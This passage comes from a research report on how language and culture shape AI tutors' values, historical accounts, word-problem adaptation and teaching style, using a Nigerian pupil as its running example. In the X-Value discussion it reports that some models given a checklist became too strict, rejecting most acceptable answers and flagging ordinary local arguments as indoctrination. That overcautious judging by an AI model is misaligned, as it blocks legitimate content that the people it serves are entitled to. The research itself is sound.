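Japan's negative score also comes mostly from its survey score. The advice for Japan averaged about 3.7, close to the 3.9 for Nigeria, but Japan's survey score was about 4.1 and Nigeria's about 2.1. Similar advice therefore produced a negative score for Japan and a positive one for Nigeria. Because there are so many doubts about the survey scores, this reversal is weak evidence of a stereotype.

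The effect of the label is slightly better evidence for one. Mentioning Japan made the advice more collectivist, lowering the score for replies in Japanese from 3.90 to 3.63. Replies in English that named Japan scored 3.50. But mentioning Mexico lowered the score by even more, so the models may just treat most countries outside the West as more family-minded.

### Whether moral differences survive translation

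A model's answers can change with language and still leave out most of the difference between cultures. Suppose people in one country rate divorce 8 out of 10 on average and people in another rate it 2. If a model answers 8 in the first country's language and 6 in the second's, its answers differ by only two points, while the countries' averages differ by six.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked for this kind of shrinkage in one model, GPT-4o mini. They used 13 questions from the WVS and its European counterpart that ask how justifiable something is, such as tax cheating, abortion or the death penalty. For each country, they asked the questions in the languages that the interviewers had used there, ten times each, and weighted the answers by how many interviews took place in each language. They measured the distance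 between two countries A and B across n questions as follows:

distance = √( sum of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)² / n )

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two countries' average answers to question i. The researchers calculated the distance once from people's answers and once from the model's, then compared the two distances.

The model's answers varied between languages, but they differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's answers did. Within each group, the differences between countries were about the same as in people's answers or slightly larger. The model's answers matched people's best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

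The shrinkage came mainly from questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers clustered around typical Western ones in every language. Vicario and colleagues describe the model in one place as more restrictive than people outside the West, but their discussion implies that it was more accepting, which fits better with a shift towards Western answers.

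The results were different for other topics. The model condemned bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging almost equally in every language, and more strongly than people do. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. A tutor built on such a model might therefore be stricter than Kemi's neighbours about dodging a bus fare and more Western about divorce. Language also changes the answers to questions about disputed history, which raises separate problems.

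The study includes Nigeria, where about 55% of the interviews were in English, 28% in Hausa, 14% in Yoruba and 3% in Igbo, so the model's score for Nigeria mostly reflects its answers in English. If it answered differently in Yoruba, the national figure would barely change. Averages like this help compare countries, but they are little help in choosing the tutor's language for a class in Ibadan, even if a tutor should match them. The study also tested only one small model from an older generation.

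A model can also express one set of values but be bad at recognising values in someone else's writing. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognise values, using X-Value, a benchmark of 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages on public issues such as migration, religion and gender equality. Native speakers labelled each answer as appropriate or inappropriate. On issues with broad agreement, an answer was inappropriate if it excused wrongdoing, for example. On contested issues, it could be inappropriate because it left out important viewpoints or ignored local laws and sensitivities.

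Ten leading models were then asked to make the same judgments. Given only a definition, they were right 69% to 76% of the time overall, but some models' accuracy varied a lot by language. GPT-5.2 scored 83% in Spanish and 57% in Chinese. The Chinese questions may have been harder, since each language had its own set, but other models did much better on them.

A detailed checklist raised accuracy to between 74% and 83%, but it also made some models too strict. With the checklist, GPT-5.2 approved only 37% of the answers that native speakers had found acceptable. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misclassified ordinary local ways of arguing as indoctrination.

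X-Value uses the researchers' own standard of appropriateness and does not measure a model's own values. It is relevant here because studies like Jeripity Venkata's use AI judges to score replies in several languages, and those judges may be less accurate in some languages than in others. A tutor commenting on Kemi's essay has to make similar judgements about her arguments.

### When the wording changes the answer

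All these studies assume that a model has reasonably stable values to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that it often does not. They gave five models 180 survey questions and varied the format without changing what the questions meant. In one version 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and in another the order was reversed. They also varied whether the model had to answer with a number or with the words.

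Every model changed a significant share of its answers. The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the size of the shifts with the differences between 15 countries, including Nigeria. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the shifts from formatting were often larger. A researcher might therefore place a model near Germany with the options in one order and somewhere else with the order reversed.

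This comparison makes the models look a little worse than they are, because the differences between countries were already small. On a question with four options, one step is 0.33, so 0.114 is about a third of a step. But many of these studies are designed to detect small differences between countries.

Khan and colleagues also cautioned that a model that resembles one culture on some topics may not resemble it on others, so a short questionnaire is a poor guide to the topics it leaves out. They found that models answered erratically when told to take a particular culture's perspective, even with optimised prompts. They also reran part of an earlier study in which models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold once indifference was an allowed answer. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, Qwen's leaning towards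 China was similarly fragile.

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, varied the order of the questions and found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but different ones in Chinese and English, which suggests that at least some of the change between languages is more than noise. Their models were older, though, and changing the order of the questions is a milder test than reversing the answer options. Moore and colleagues, cited by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, found that larger models were relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, but less so on controversial topics, where a tutor's values matter most.

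In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, about 87% of repeated answers matched the most common one. The repeats changed the models' settings but not the wording of the question, so this figure doesn't show whether the answers would stay the same if the question were reworded. The consistency of the main result is better evidence that the findings are reliable. Naming the nationality in English worked best for both questionnaires and for nearly all the models. Random instability is unlikely to produce the same ranking each time, or to put the same four countries on top for models from three continents.

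Dilemmas avoid the problem of option order because the model writes its own answers. Those answers are still sensitive to wording, and Jeripity Venkata used only one version of each dilemma. Answers to a second version of the eldest child's dilemma, in which the parents are healthy or the writer sounds less eager to go, might have scored quite differently.

The objection therefore weakens fine distinctions most. A shift of 0.14 points between English and a local language, or a ranking of countries with similar scores, could easily disappear if the questions were reworded. The broad lean towards the values of a few wealthy countries is much harder to attribute to wording, because it appears across different models, questionnaires and languages. A school that wanted to check its own tutor would need to ask each question in several wordings, in every language its pupils use, and look at the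 spread of the answers as well as the average.

The spread also matters to pupils. Kemi will ask only once about leaving home, in her own words. If a classmate phrases the same question differently and gets advice that leans the other way, neither will know that the wording caused the difference.

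## How the language of a question changes the history a model tells

Kemi's question about who invented the radio looks more factual than her essay topic, but the answer may still depend on the language she asks in. Models learn from what people in each country write, so a Russian pupil and an Italian pupil may get different accounts from the same model.

### Credit for inventions

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues asked eleven models (five Chinese, five American and one European) about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The questions came in twelve languages and were either open ("Who invented the radio?") or named two rivals. Every model answered each question five times. Two models then coded the answers, though neither coded its own, and they agreed 98.4% of the time on whether an answer named a particular person.

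Of the 75,896 coded answers, 60.5% treated the credit as open, 34.9% gave a main figure but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and only 4.6% presented one person as the undisputed inventor. About four-fifths of the questions named two rivals. When the question named nobody, the share of answers presenting one undisputed inventor was 11.2%, so a pupil would probably get such answers more often than the overall figure suggests. The share also varied widely by topic. Over both forms of question, models gave a single name in 23.6% of answers about insulin, where the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu has a rival claim to Frederick Banting's, but in only 0.8% of answers about the radio.

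The language of the question affected which names came up. The researchers linked each claimant to the main language of the country most associated with his claim. For the radio, these were the shares of answers that named each man:

| Claimant | Associated language | Asked in that language | Asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi | Italian | 100% | 98% |
| Popov | Russian | 85% | 48% |
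| Tesla | English | 72% | 71% |
| Landell de Moura | Portuguese | 56% | 51% |
| Bose | Hindi | 36% | 29% |

Popov appeared 37 percentage points more often when the question was in Russian, the largest increase for anyone in the study. Marconi appeared almost every time, so a pupil who asks in Russian will usually hear about both men, while one who asks in another language has roughly an even chance of hearing about Popov. These figures come mostly from questions that named two claimants, so the shares for Kemi's open question could be quite different.

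Across all the disputes, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the odds of naming him by about 80%. The odds ratio was 1.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.33 to 2.43. This does not mean that his name appeared 80% more often. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a claimant who appears in half the answers has odds of 1, and one who appears in 90% has odds of 9. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 makes a large difference to a name that appears half the time and almost none to one that is nearly always there:

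| Share naming him in other languages | Odds | Odds × 1.8 | Share in his own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 90% | 9 | 16.2 | 94% |
| 98% | 49 | 88.2 | 99% |

Many of the claimants were already near the top of this scale, so the average gain was only 6.3 percentage points. Popov's odds rose about sixfold. For open questions alone, the overall odds ratio was 3.01, which suggests that language matters more when the pupil doesn't name anyone.

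The Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language. But fame does not explain every case where language made no difference. Thomas Edison appeared in 84% of answers about the light bulb both in English and in other languages, even though his share had room to rise. Paulescu appeared no more often in Romanian than in other languages.

### Disputed events and borders

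Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 contested statements about Romania's past, in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, rate their agreement from 1 to 10, and then write a short essay, which another model scored.

Answers hardly differed between languages on some statements, such as that Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust there. On other statements, answers divided along national lines. Answers in Hungarian had an agreement score of only 0.38 with the majority view across all models and languages on whether Transylvania had a mostly Romanian population in 1918. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on whether the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu did undeniable good for people's welfare in his early years.

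The models also gave inconsistent answers within a single language. When the researchers repeated the yes-or-no questions four times, the answers all matched in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. If a model answers yes in Romanian and no in Hungarian, the difference may therefore come from this inconsistency rather than from the language. Inconsistency is a less likely explanation for the Russian results, which were the most consistent on average but far from the majority on two statements.

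Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 political issues, with three wordings of each question. Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, so the researchers asked about them in both languages. Only seven models could handle the translated questions, and their stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases, or 18 out of 49. In one case, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's position in Turkish.

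These stances were not very firm, since every model reversed at least one when the researchers reworded the English question. Across the seven models, changing the language altered 30 stances over 18 issues, while a brief opposing argument altered 27 over 24 issues. Issues tested in two languages also had two chances to count as a change. Language is clearly a strong influence, but perhaps not much stronger than a sentence of argument from the pupil.

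The language of the question also matters less for some tasks. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, had models score the histories of countries, and translating the prompts for five of the countries barely changed the scores. This may be partly because the models often reasoned in English whatever language the prompt was in. Giving a numerical score also leaves less room for national stories than answering a question about who invented something or who owns an island.

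### The influence of the model's maker

A Chinese model that favours China when it answers in Chinese might do so because of the language or because of its developer. Buyl and colleagues found the two hard to separate, partly because a developer's location affects which languages its model is trained on. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tried to separate them by asking models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States the same questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English.

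The researchers began with 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its international dialling code. On these questions, language usually had more influence. Human evaluators found that 56% of the English answers from the Chinese model, Qwen, matched the facts for the United States and 9% matched those for China.

They then asked each model 64 questions, covering four disputes in four formats and four languages. Three of the disputes involve Korea: the legacy of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, the islands that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, and Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean women. The Korean model, Bllossom, gave 48 answers on these three, of which 31 favored Korea, 6 favored the other country and 11 favored neither. Its answers favored Korea 7 times out of 12 in Korean, 8 in Chinese, 7 in Japanese and 9 in English, so the language of the question can't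 explain its leaning toward Korea.

The other models favored their home country's position less consistently. None of the 16 answers from Rakuten's Japanese model supported Japan's claim to the islands, and nine supported Korea's. Qwen's answers favored China's position on Goguryeo in six of eight cases in Korean and Chinese, but in only one of eight in Japanese and English. These were small, older models that answered each question once, so individual results may be due to chance. The question format also affected the answers. When Kim and Kim only asked for an opinion, 12 of Bllossom's 16 answers and 14 of GPT-4's took no side. Their other formats pushed the models to choose, which exposes leanings that a pupil's open question might not.

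The maker's influence is easiest to see on subjects that its government cares about. Alali and colleagues asked nine models five direct questions about Chinese policy, including on Tibet and the South China Sea. The Chinese model DeepSeek supported the government on all five, while the other eight models did so in only 3 of 40 cases. The researchers then tried four other ways of asking, such as adding an opposing argument or changing the language. Judged by the majority of its answers under each method, DeepSeek kept four of its five positions throughout but changed its answer on human rights in Xinjiang under two of the methods. At least one wording of the direct question on minority rights also produced the opposite answer. Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*,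 though this does not prove that the regulations caused these answers.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model's developers filtered Russian-language web text on topics where Russian law suppresses other views, because they did not want the model to learn only the state's version. The history a model tells when asked in Russian could therefore depend on whether its developers filtered such text.

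### Why the accounts differ between languages

The language of a question most likely affects the answer because people write different things about the same event in different languages. Wikipedia is a good test of this because all its editions are supposed to follow a policy of neutrality. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) compared the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two of the 119 sources appeared in more than one edition. About 91% of the Romanian article's citations supported a Romanian view of the battle, while the Hungarian article cited the two sides almost equally.

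Some of this separation arises simply because editors cite books they can read. A model trained on these articles will still learn from different evidence in each language.

National involvement in a war seems to affect how it is described more than language itself does. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compares how 20 Wikipedia editions described 158 wars since 1900. The accounts differed when an edition's language community had fought in the war, and were much more alike when it had not. Some editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than its enemies, while others portrayed it as less powerful.

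News in the training data adds to these differences. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched large collections of web text used in pretraining for articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In English, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it. State media made up less than 1% of the English text but 17.8% of the Uyghur and 7.0% of the Hausa. Nearly all the Hausa state media pages came from outlets with editorial independence, so a large share is not necessarily propaganda. But in a language with little other text, a few newsrooms can strongly influence a model's training text.

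None of these studies traces a model's answer back to a specific text. Guey and colleagues tested one simple version of the explanation, that a model names Popov more in Russian because Russian Wikipedia has more about him. Adjusting for the length of each claimant's article barely reduced the effect of language. They also counted kinds of official honours, such as stamps, statues and national holidays, and found a stronger language effect for claimants with more of them. Popov had all eight kinds, but Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to movable-type printing, had none and still gained 11 points in Korean. The cause may be how people write about these figures across news, schoolbooks and websites, which nobody has measured.

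### What these tests leave out

None of the four studies of disputed history and politics tested an AI tutor with pupils. Guey and colleagues used no system prompt, and none of the studies supplied a curriculum. A tutor instructed to present disputes fairly, or given a chapter on the radio, might answer quite differently. It might also wait for the pupil to guess before naming anyone.

The studies also didn't test Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo. No Nigerian has a claim to inventing the radio, so a model asked in Yoruba who invented it would probably give an account drawn from English-language sources, but this is a guess.

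### Three ways to answer a disputed question

Whoever sets up a history tutor can have it give the same answer in every language, follow the national textbook, or present several accounts with their sources.

If a tutor gave the same answer in every language, Kemi would read the same thing about the radio in English and Yoruba, and so would a pupil in Moscow. This would remove the hidden effect of language, and a school could check that it had by asking in each language and comparing the replies. But someone has to choose the common answer. If they chose the name that models already give most reliably, every pupil would learn about Marconi, and even Russian pupils would lose the account in which Popov matters.

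A tutor that followed the textbook would credit Marconi if Kemi's book does, while a tutor in Russia could credit Popov. Following the textbook is the safest choice for a pupil with an exam next week, and parents and teachers can check the printed account. But the tutor would also leave out whatever the book leaves out. China's politics textbooks show that pupils can absorb an official account, though whether a government has the right to set one is a separate dispute.

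An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that models would follow such a source. They asked four older models who owns disputed territories, and gave them articles from the state media of the country linked to the question's language. The answers moved towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. A tutor with only one side's material would probably behave in much the same way, although the experiment used state media rather than textbooks.

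A tutor that gave several accounts could tell Kemi that Popov demonstrated a receiver in St Petersburg in 1895, that Marconi applied for a British patent in 1896 and turned the technology into a business, and that this is partly why Russians and Italians honour different men. It could name a source for each claim and ask her what she thinks counts as inventing something. She would learn more history, but she might only have wanted a name for her homework.

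Some evidence suggests that models can answer more consistently across languages if they have the right material and instructions. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from all the countries claiming a territory, every model was more consistent across languages than when it saw one country's articles. The models also agreed less with Wikipedia about who owned each territory, so more viewpoints did not make them more accurate by that standard.

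Creanga and colleagues had a model summarise Romanian and Turkish accounts of a night attack in 1462. Given a plain request, it tended to pick a side and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. When they told it to preserve the disagreement and say who claims what, it scored 1.00. The test covered only one event, and another model judged the summaries using a definition of neutrality much like the wording of the instructions. Still, a school could add such an instruction to a system prompt with little effort.

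The instruction would do harm if a tutor applied it to everything, so someone has to decide which questions are open. The evidence establishes Romania's responsibility for the Holocaust on its territory, and a tutor that presented denial as one more account would mislead pupils. When sources disagree about casualty figures or dates, a tutor should report the disagreement but also say which sources are better supported.

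For the radio, a tutor could combine the last two options. It could tell Kemi which name her textbook gives, to prepare her for the exam, and briefly explain why a pupil in Moscow would write a different name.

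## Values in exercises, stories and teaching style

Kemi may suspect that a history answer takes a side, but she has much less reason to suspect a percentages exercise or a folk tale. Hardly any pupil looks for values in how a tutor asks questions.

### What models change in a word problem

Teachers have long rewritten word problems so that pupils recognise the people and things in them, and models can now do this in seconds. Suchdev and Lovato report that India's national textbook council has used AI to translate its books for the first two grades from English into 22 languages. In their own audit, published in June 2026, they asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 English problems from a widely used set of primary-school maths questions. The translations were into Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for pupils in Pakistan, and Sicilian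 and Italian for pupils in Italy. They told each model to act as a primary-school teacher in that country and make the problem fit the pupils' culture, but did not specify what to change.

The researchers traced 6,489 details, such as names, foods, places and customs, from the English problems into the 1,260 new versions the models wrote. They noted whether the model kept each one, swapped it for a local equivalent, made it vaguer, turned it into something else or dropped it. The models swapped 96% of people's names, 94% of currency names and about 87% of foods. They almost always kept life events such as weddings, and they always kept "third-graders", although Pakistani schools call that year Class 3 and Indian schools call it Standard 3.

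All three models made the same kind of change in 62.5% of cases, but they also chose the same replacement in only 33.5%. Sarah might become Giulia in one model's Italian version, Sofia in another's and Chiara in the third's. As Suchdev and Lovato say, such differences aren't a fault in themselves, since all three are good Italian names. They worry more that each model kept returning to the same few choices.

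They measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is one name's share of all the names, and the sum runs over every different name. Sixteen equally common names give an entropy of 4 bits, and four give 2. Adaptation lowered the entropy of people's names by 2.64 bits on average, as if a model had replaced every six names with one. Each prompt contained only one problem, so a model had no record that it had already used Sofia.

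Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, but names account for about half of the average fall, and many other categories hardly changed. Some of the measured fall may come from the method, which compared the English originals with new versions that Google had translated back into English. For instance, the variety of life events appeared to fall even though models kept 93% of them unchanged.

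Repeated names could matter more in Nigeria than in Italy, because a Nigerian name often shows whether a family is Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa, and whether it is Christian or Muslim. A tutor that reuses a handful of Yoruba names could give a class in Ibadan hundreds of problems with no Muslim child in them. This is a guess, because the audit included no African language.

### Eggs at Eid and the wrong currency

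Some adaptations mixed two cultures. In Urdu and Sindhi, the models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition at Eid, although egg hunting is not an Eid custom.

Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh. Although the prompt specified that the pupils were in India, the models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 mentions of money in Bengali, while the Hindi versions always used Indian rupees. One Bengali version replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh. Yoruba has a similar problem because people also speak it in Benin, where a tutor might well give prices in Nigerian naira.

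A pupil would probably notice the wrong currency, but other assumptions are harder to see. One example is the tooth fairy problem that Claude adapted for Sicilian pupils. The fairy leaves Sharon $5 for her first tooth, $1 for each of the next three and $0.50 for each of the last two, for a total of $9.

| Part of the problem | Original | Sicilian version | Should it have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
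| Child | Sharon | Carmela | Yes |
| Currency | Dollars | Euros | Yes |
| Amounts | 5, 1 and half of 1 | The same | No, they are still believable |
| Who pays | Tooth fairy | Tooth fairy | Perhaps, as many Italian children know a tooth mouse instead |
| Custom | Money for lost teeth | The same | No, Italian children get money too |

The result is reasonable for Sicily, but the same swaps would work badly for a nine-year-old in Ibadan. Five naira buys nothing, and she may never have heard of a fairy who pays for teeth. A better version would multiply the amounts by 100 and change where the money comes from. An uncle could give her 500 naira on her birthday, three cousins 100 each and two neighbours 50 each, which makes 900. Or her mother could pay her the same sums for six household chores. The arithmetic is identical, but the first version shows relatives and neighbours being generous, while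 the second treats helping at home as paid work. Anyone who adapts the problem properly has to choose which picture of family life to present.

The audit shows what the models changed but not whether the changes suited anyone. Neither of the two people who labelled the details knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, though they consulted colleagues about doubtful cases. No pupils tried the problems, the researchers used only one prompt, and the models date from mid-2025.

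It is also unclear how much a familiar setting helps. In a talk on the audit, Suchdev and Lovato cite a 1985 study of child street vendors in Recife, Brazil, who got 98% of their sums right while selling but only 37% on paper. But in the study itself, the 37% was for sums written without any context, and the children got about 74% of written word problems right. Some context clearly helped them, but the study did not compare local word problems with foreign ones.

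### The morals models draw from stories

Values are much more explicit when a teacher asks for the moral of a story. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who has saved nothing. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share it. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested whether the morals models draw from stories vary as much as those people draw.

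Researchers took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and used software to translate every summary into the languages of all 14 countries. For each of the 196 versions, three people who lived in the matching country and spoke the language wrote a moral, for a total of 588. The researchers also asked seven models to write morals for the same texts while imagining being a native speaker who grew up in that country.

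Other software then turned each moral into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two morals is the cosine of the angle between their lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the lists point the same way, and a score near 0 means the morals have little in common. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages scored 0.42 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.57 and GPT-4o 0.68, so their morals varied less across languages. According to the study's text, two smaller models varied more than people did, but its table of results shows all seven models varying less.

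Nearly all of the 14 morals GPT-4o gave for a Dutch detective novel mentioned justice, as did half of Gemini's, but only one of the 14 human morals printed beside them did. A Czech reader's moral was that "even an old hand can make a mistake", and a Korean reader's was that it is sometimes better not to know.

The human morals hardly differed by culture, so the models had little cultural difference to erase. Two people writing in the same language scored only about 0.01 higher for similarity than two people writing in different languages, which means two Hungarians disagreed almost as much as a Hungarian and a Korean. The models mostly lost the ordinary variety among individual readers, which a teacher would also want in a class discussion.

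Wu and Piper also had models label the morals with ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. When GPT-4o did the labelling, these were some of the results:

| Value | Human morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (safety, harmony, stability) | 17% | 45% | 24% |
| Self-direction (independent thought and action) | 16% | 43% | 33% |
| Benevolence (care for people close to you) | 13% | 33% | 27% |
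| Tradition | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Power | 3% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-4o's morals expressed each of the first three values about 2.6 times as often as people's did, so the balance between independence and care for others stayed the same. In Jeripity Venkata's study, by contrast, the models' advice leaned towards personal choice. GPT-4o seems to state popular values more often than people do, without favouring the individual. More than a third of the human morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with under 3% of the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, it found values in far more of the human morals, but still in fewer than in the models'.

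The instructions may explain part of the difference. The prompt told models to reflect values that are widely accepted in the country, which encourages safe answers, while people only had to write the story's central lesson. Wu and Piper also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-written, which could have made people seem more original. Restoring the discarded morals did not change the main results.

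In a separate survey, readers consistently preferred story morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people, including people from their own country. A teacher who asks an AI tutor for the moral of a Yoruba tortoise tale will probably like the answer. She would notice the loss of variety only if she compared thirty pupils' answers and found the same lesson in most of them. Readers' preferences could also make the problem worse, because preference tuning trains models to produce whatever raters like.

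### How learner-centred teaching travelled

A teaching method can carry values too. Learner-centred teaching gives pupils considerable control over what they learn and how. In *Is learner-centred education 'best practice'?*, the education researcher Michele Schweisfurth describes three claims that helped it spread. Supporters said it would free pupils from authoritarian teachers and prepare them for democracy, help them learn more, and give them the flexibility and critical thinking that modern economies need. UNICEF and other agencies promoted it, and from the 1990s it appeared in education policies almost everywhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

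When reforms in Botswana failed to change how teachers taught, people usually blamed technical problems with how officials had introduced the reforms. Tabulawa (1997), in *Pedagogical classroom practice and the social context*, argued that this explanation wrongly treats a teaching method as free of values. In learner-centred teaching, children are expected to question adults, so adopting it means changing how adults and children in a society treat each other. In *International aid agencies, learner-centred pedagogy and political democratisation* (2003), he argued that the method's real appeal to aid agencies was political and ideological, although they usually described its benefits as educational.

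The classroom tradition it was meant to replace was also partly foreign. Tabulawa traces authoritarian teaching in Africa to both older customs and colonial rule, and formal schooling was largely imported.

Schweisfurth's 2011 review, *Learner-centred education in developing country contexts*, covered 72 articles from one journal and found a history "riddled with stories of failures grand and small". Some teachers moved pupils into groups but went on lecturing from the front, so fewer children could see or hear. Others left too many decisions to pupils who were not ready for them. Classes were large, training was short, and exams still rewarded memorising. Many teachers also had to work in English, which made them more likely to read from the textbook.

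A larger review by Sakata, Bremner and Cameron, *A Systematic Review of the Implementation of Learner-Centered Pedagogy*, examined 94 articles from 2001 to 2020 and also found that most classrooms remained mainly teacher-centred. It describes a survey by the education researcher Gerald Guthrie, who found no success story in any of 142 countries and recommended improving traditional teaching instead. But Guthrie left out paywalled articles and relied on his own judgement about which studies to include.

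If teachers never really adopted a method, its failure is weak evidence of what it would do for pupils. Bremner, Sakata and Cameron (2022) looked at results in 62 of the same studies in *The outcomes of learner-centred pedagogy*. Only nine measured learning objectively. All nine were positive, but most were small, and several had no proper comparison group. Many more reported gains in confidence or motivation, mostly based on what teachers and pupils said.

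Better evidence comes from ten randomised experiments in Latin America and the Caribbean, in which 17,006 young children learned by solving realistic problems together. In *Effect of Inquiry and Problem-Based Pedagogy on Learning*, Bando, Näslund-Hadley and Gertler found that after seven months the children's scores were 0.18 SD higher in maths and 0.14 SD higher in science. They found similar results across settings, but boys gained substantially more than girls.

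An experiment in Costa Rican secondary schools had the opposite result. Berlinski and Busso (2017), in *Challenges in educational reform*, tested maths lessons that gave pupils a more active role. Teachers followed the programme closely, but pupils in ordinary lessons learned significantly more. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, reports that classroom interaction got worse during the programme. The 2022 review's search would probably have missed this study because the study's summary never uses the term "learner-centred". That may be one reason the review found no negative results.

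The method can therefore help pupils outside the countries that promoted it, but it doesn't always, and the best positive evidence comes from outside Africa. Schweisfurth wants to keep the method and proposes seven principles that schools can adapt, including mutual respect, real dialogue and lessons that build on what pupils already know. In *Towards Culturally Contextualised Pedagogies in African Schools* (2014), she points to teachers who had already found their own mix of methods, such as Malawian teachers who used music to draw children into a lesson.

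### The usual style of an AI tutor

Many AI tutors ask questions instead of giving answers, praise the pupil, chat informally and invite her to disagree. This looks much like learner-centred teaching, so the classroom research is relevant, but all of it concerns human teachers.

The best evidence of a mismatch concerns open questions. Schweisfurth cites a study of 102 filmed lessons in Kenya, in which only 2% of questions had more than one possible answer and pupils' own questions made up 1% of the questioning. A tutor that keeps asking what a pupil thinks would be unfamiliar in those classrooms, though not necessarily unsuitable. Software avoids several of the obstacles that stopped teachers from working this way, since it can teach one pupil at a time and needs no retraining. But pupils still have exams, and one who has to reproduce a definition tomorrow may reasonably want the tutor to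 tell her what it is.

Many tutors ask closed questions. Eedi's tutor, for example, asked about the step a pupil had missed, a question that usually has one right answer. This is closer to the question-and-answer routine in the Kenyan lessons than to the reformers' ideal. A maths tutor of this kind may feel less foreign to Kemi than one that asks for her opinion on an essay topic.

Inviting pupils to disagree raises Tabulawa's objection most directly. Schweisfurth writes that respect for elders is ingrained in many African cultures, where children do not question adults or the texts adults have written. There is some evidence that teaching style can change this. Bremner and colleagues cite a study in which Turkish teachers said pupils challenged them more than earlier generations had. Some reformers wanted this change, but a parent who values obedience might not.

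These studies observed children with adults, so applying their findings to a chatbot is conjecture. Kemi may not regard the tutor as an elder, in which case she could argue with it without being rude. She might also get used to arguing and start doing it with her teacher.

The evidence for informality is weaker. One Rwandan teacher in Bremner and colleagues' review said he was pleased to have gone from being "like a king" to being his pupils' friend. But Schweisfurth warns against treating a relaxed tone as a sign of respect. Where adults normally keep more distance from children, a serious teacher can inspire trust and even affection, and some classes may find games too frivolous.

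In Yoruba, the tutor has to choose between two words for "you", *o* for equals and younger people and the respectful *ẹ* for elders. If the tutor calls Kemi *o* and she answers with *ẹ*, they are speaking as teacher and pupil, whereas if both use *o*, they are speaking as friends. English has only one "you", so a developer who wrote the tutor's instructions in English may never have thought about which relationship the tutor should have with her.

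The claim that praise conveys values is almost entirely conjecture. Praise is not among Schweisfurth's seven principles or in Bremner and colleagues' list of outcomes, but it could convey values through what it rewards. "Well done, you worked that out by yourself" praises independence, while "Well done, now you can help your brother with his" presents the same correct answer as useful to the family.

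## How well AI tutors work in languages other than English

If a tutor can't explain percentages in Yoruba, it hardly matters whether it calls Kemi *o* or *ẹ*. Most models do worse on the same task in some languages than in English, a difference known as the capability gap. The gap tends to be largest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train models on, even if many people speak them.

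### Why some languages get worse answers

The simplest reason AI tutors work less well in some other languages is a shortage of text. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, in March 2025. English made up 42.8%, Hindi 0.20% and Telugu 0.02%. Having more speakers doesn't reliably mean having more text, since Ukrainian had three times Hindi's share with about a fifteenth as many speakers.

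Developers probably get less feedback in these languages too. A company without Yoruba-speaking raters has to hope that preference tuning in English carries over.

Good tests are also scarce because they take so much work to make. For *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), software drafted translations of 500 maths problems into each of 18 languages, and native speakers checked them. They revised fewer than 10 problems in Hindi, but all 500 in Uzbek and Kazakh. Without such a test, a developer may not notice how badly its model does maths in Kazakh.

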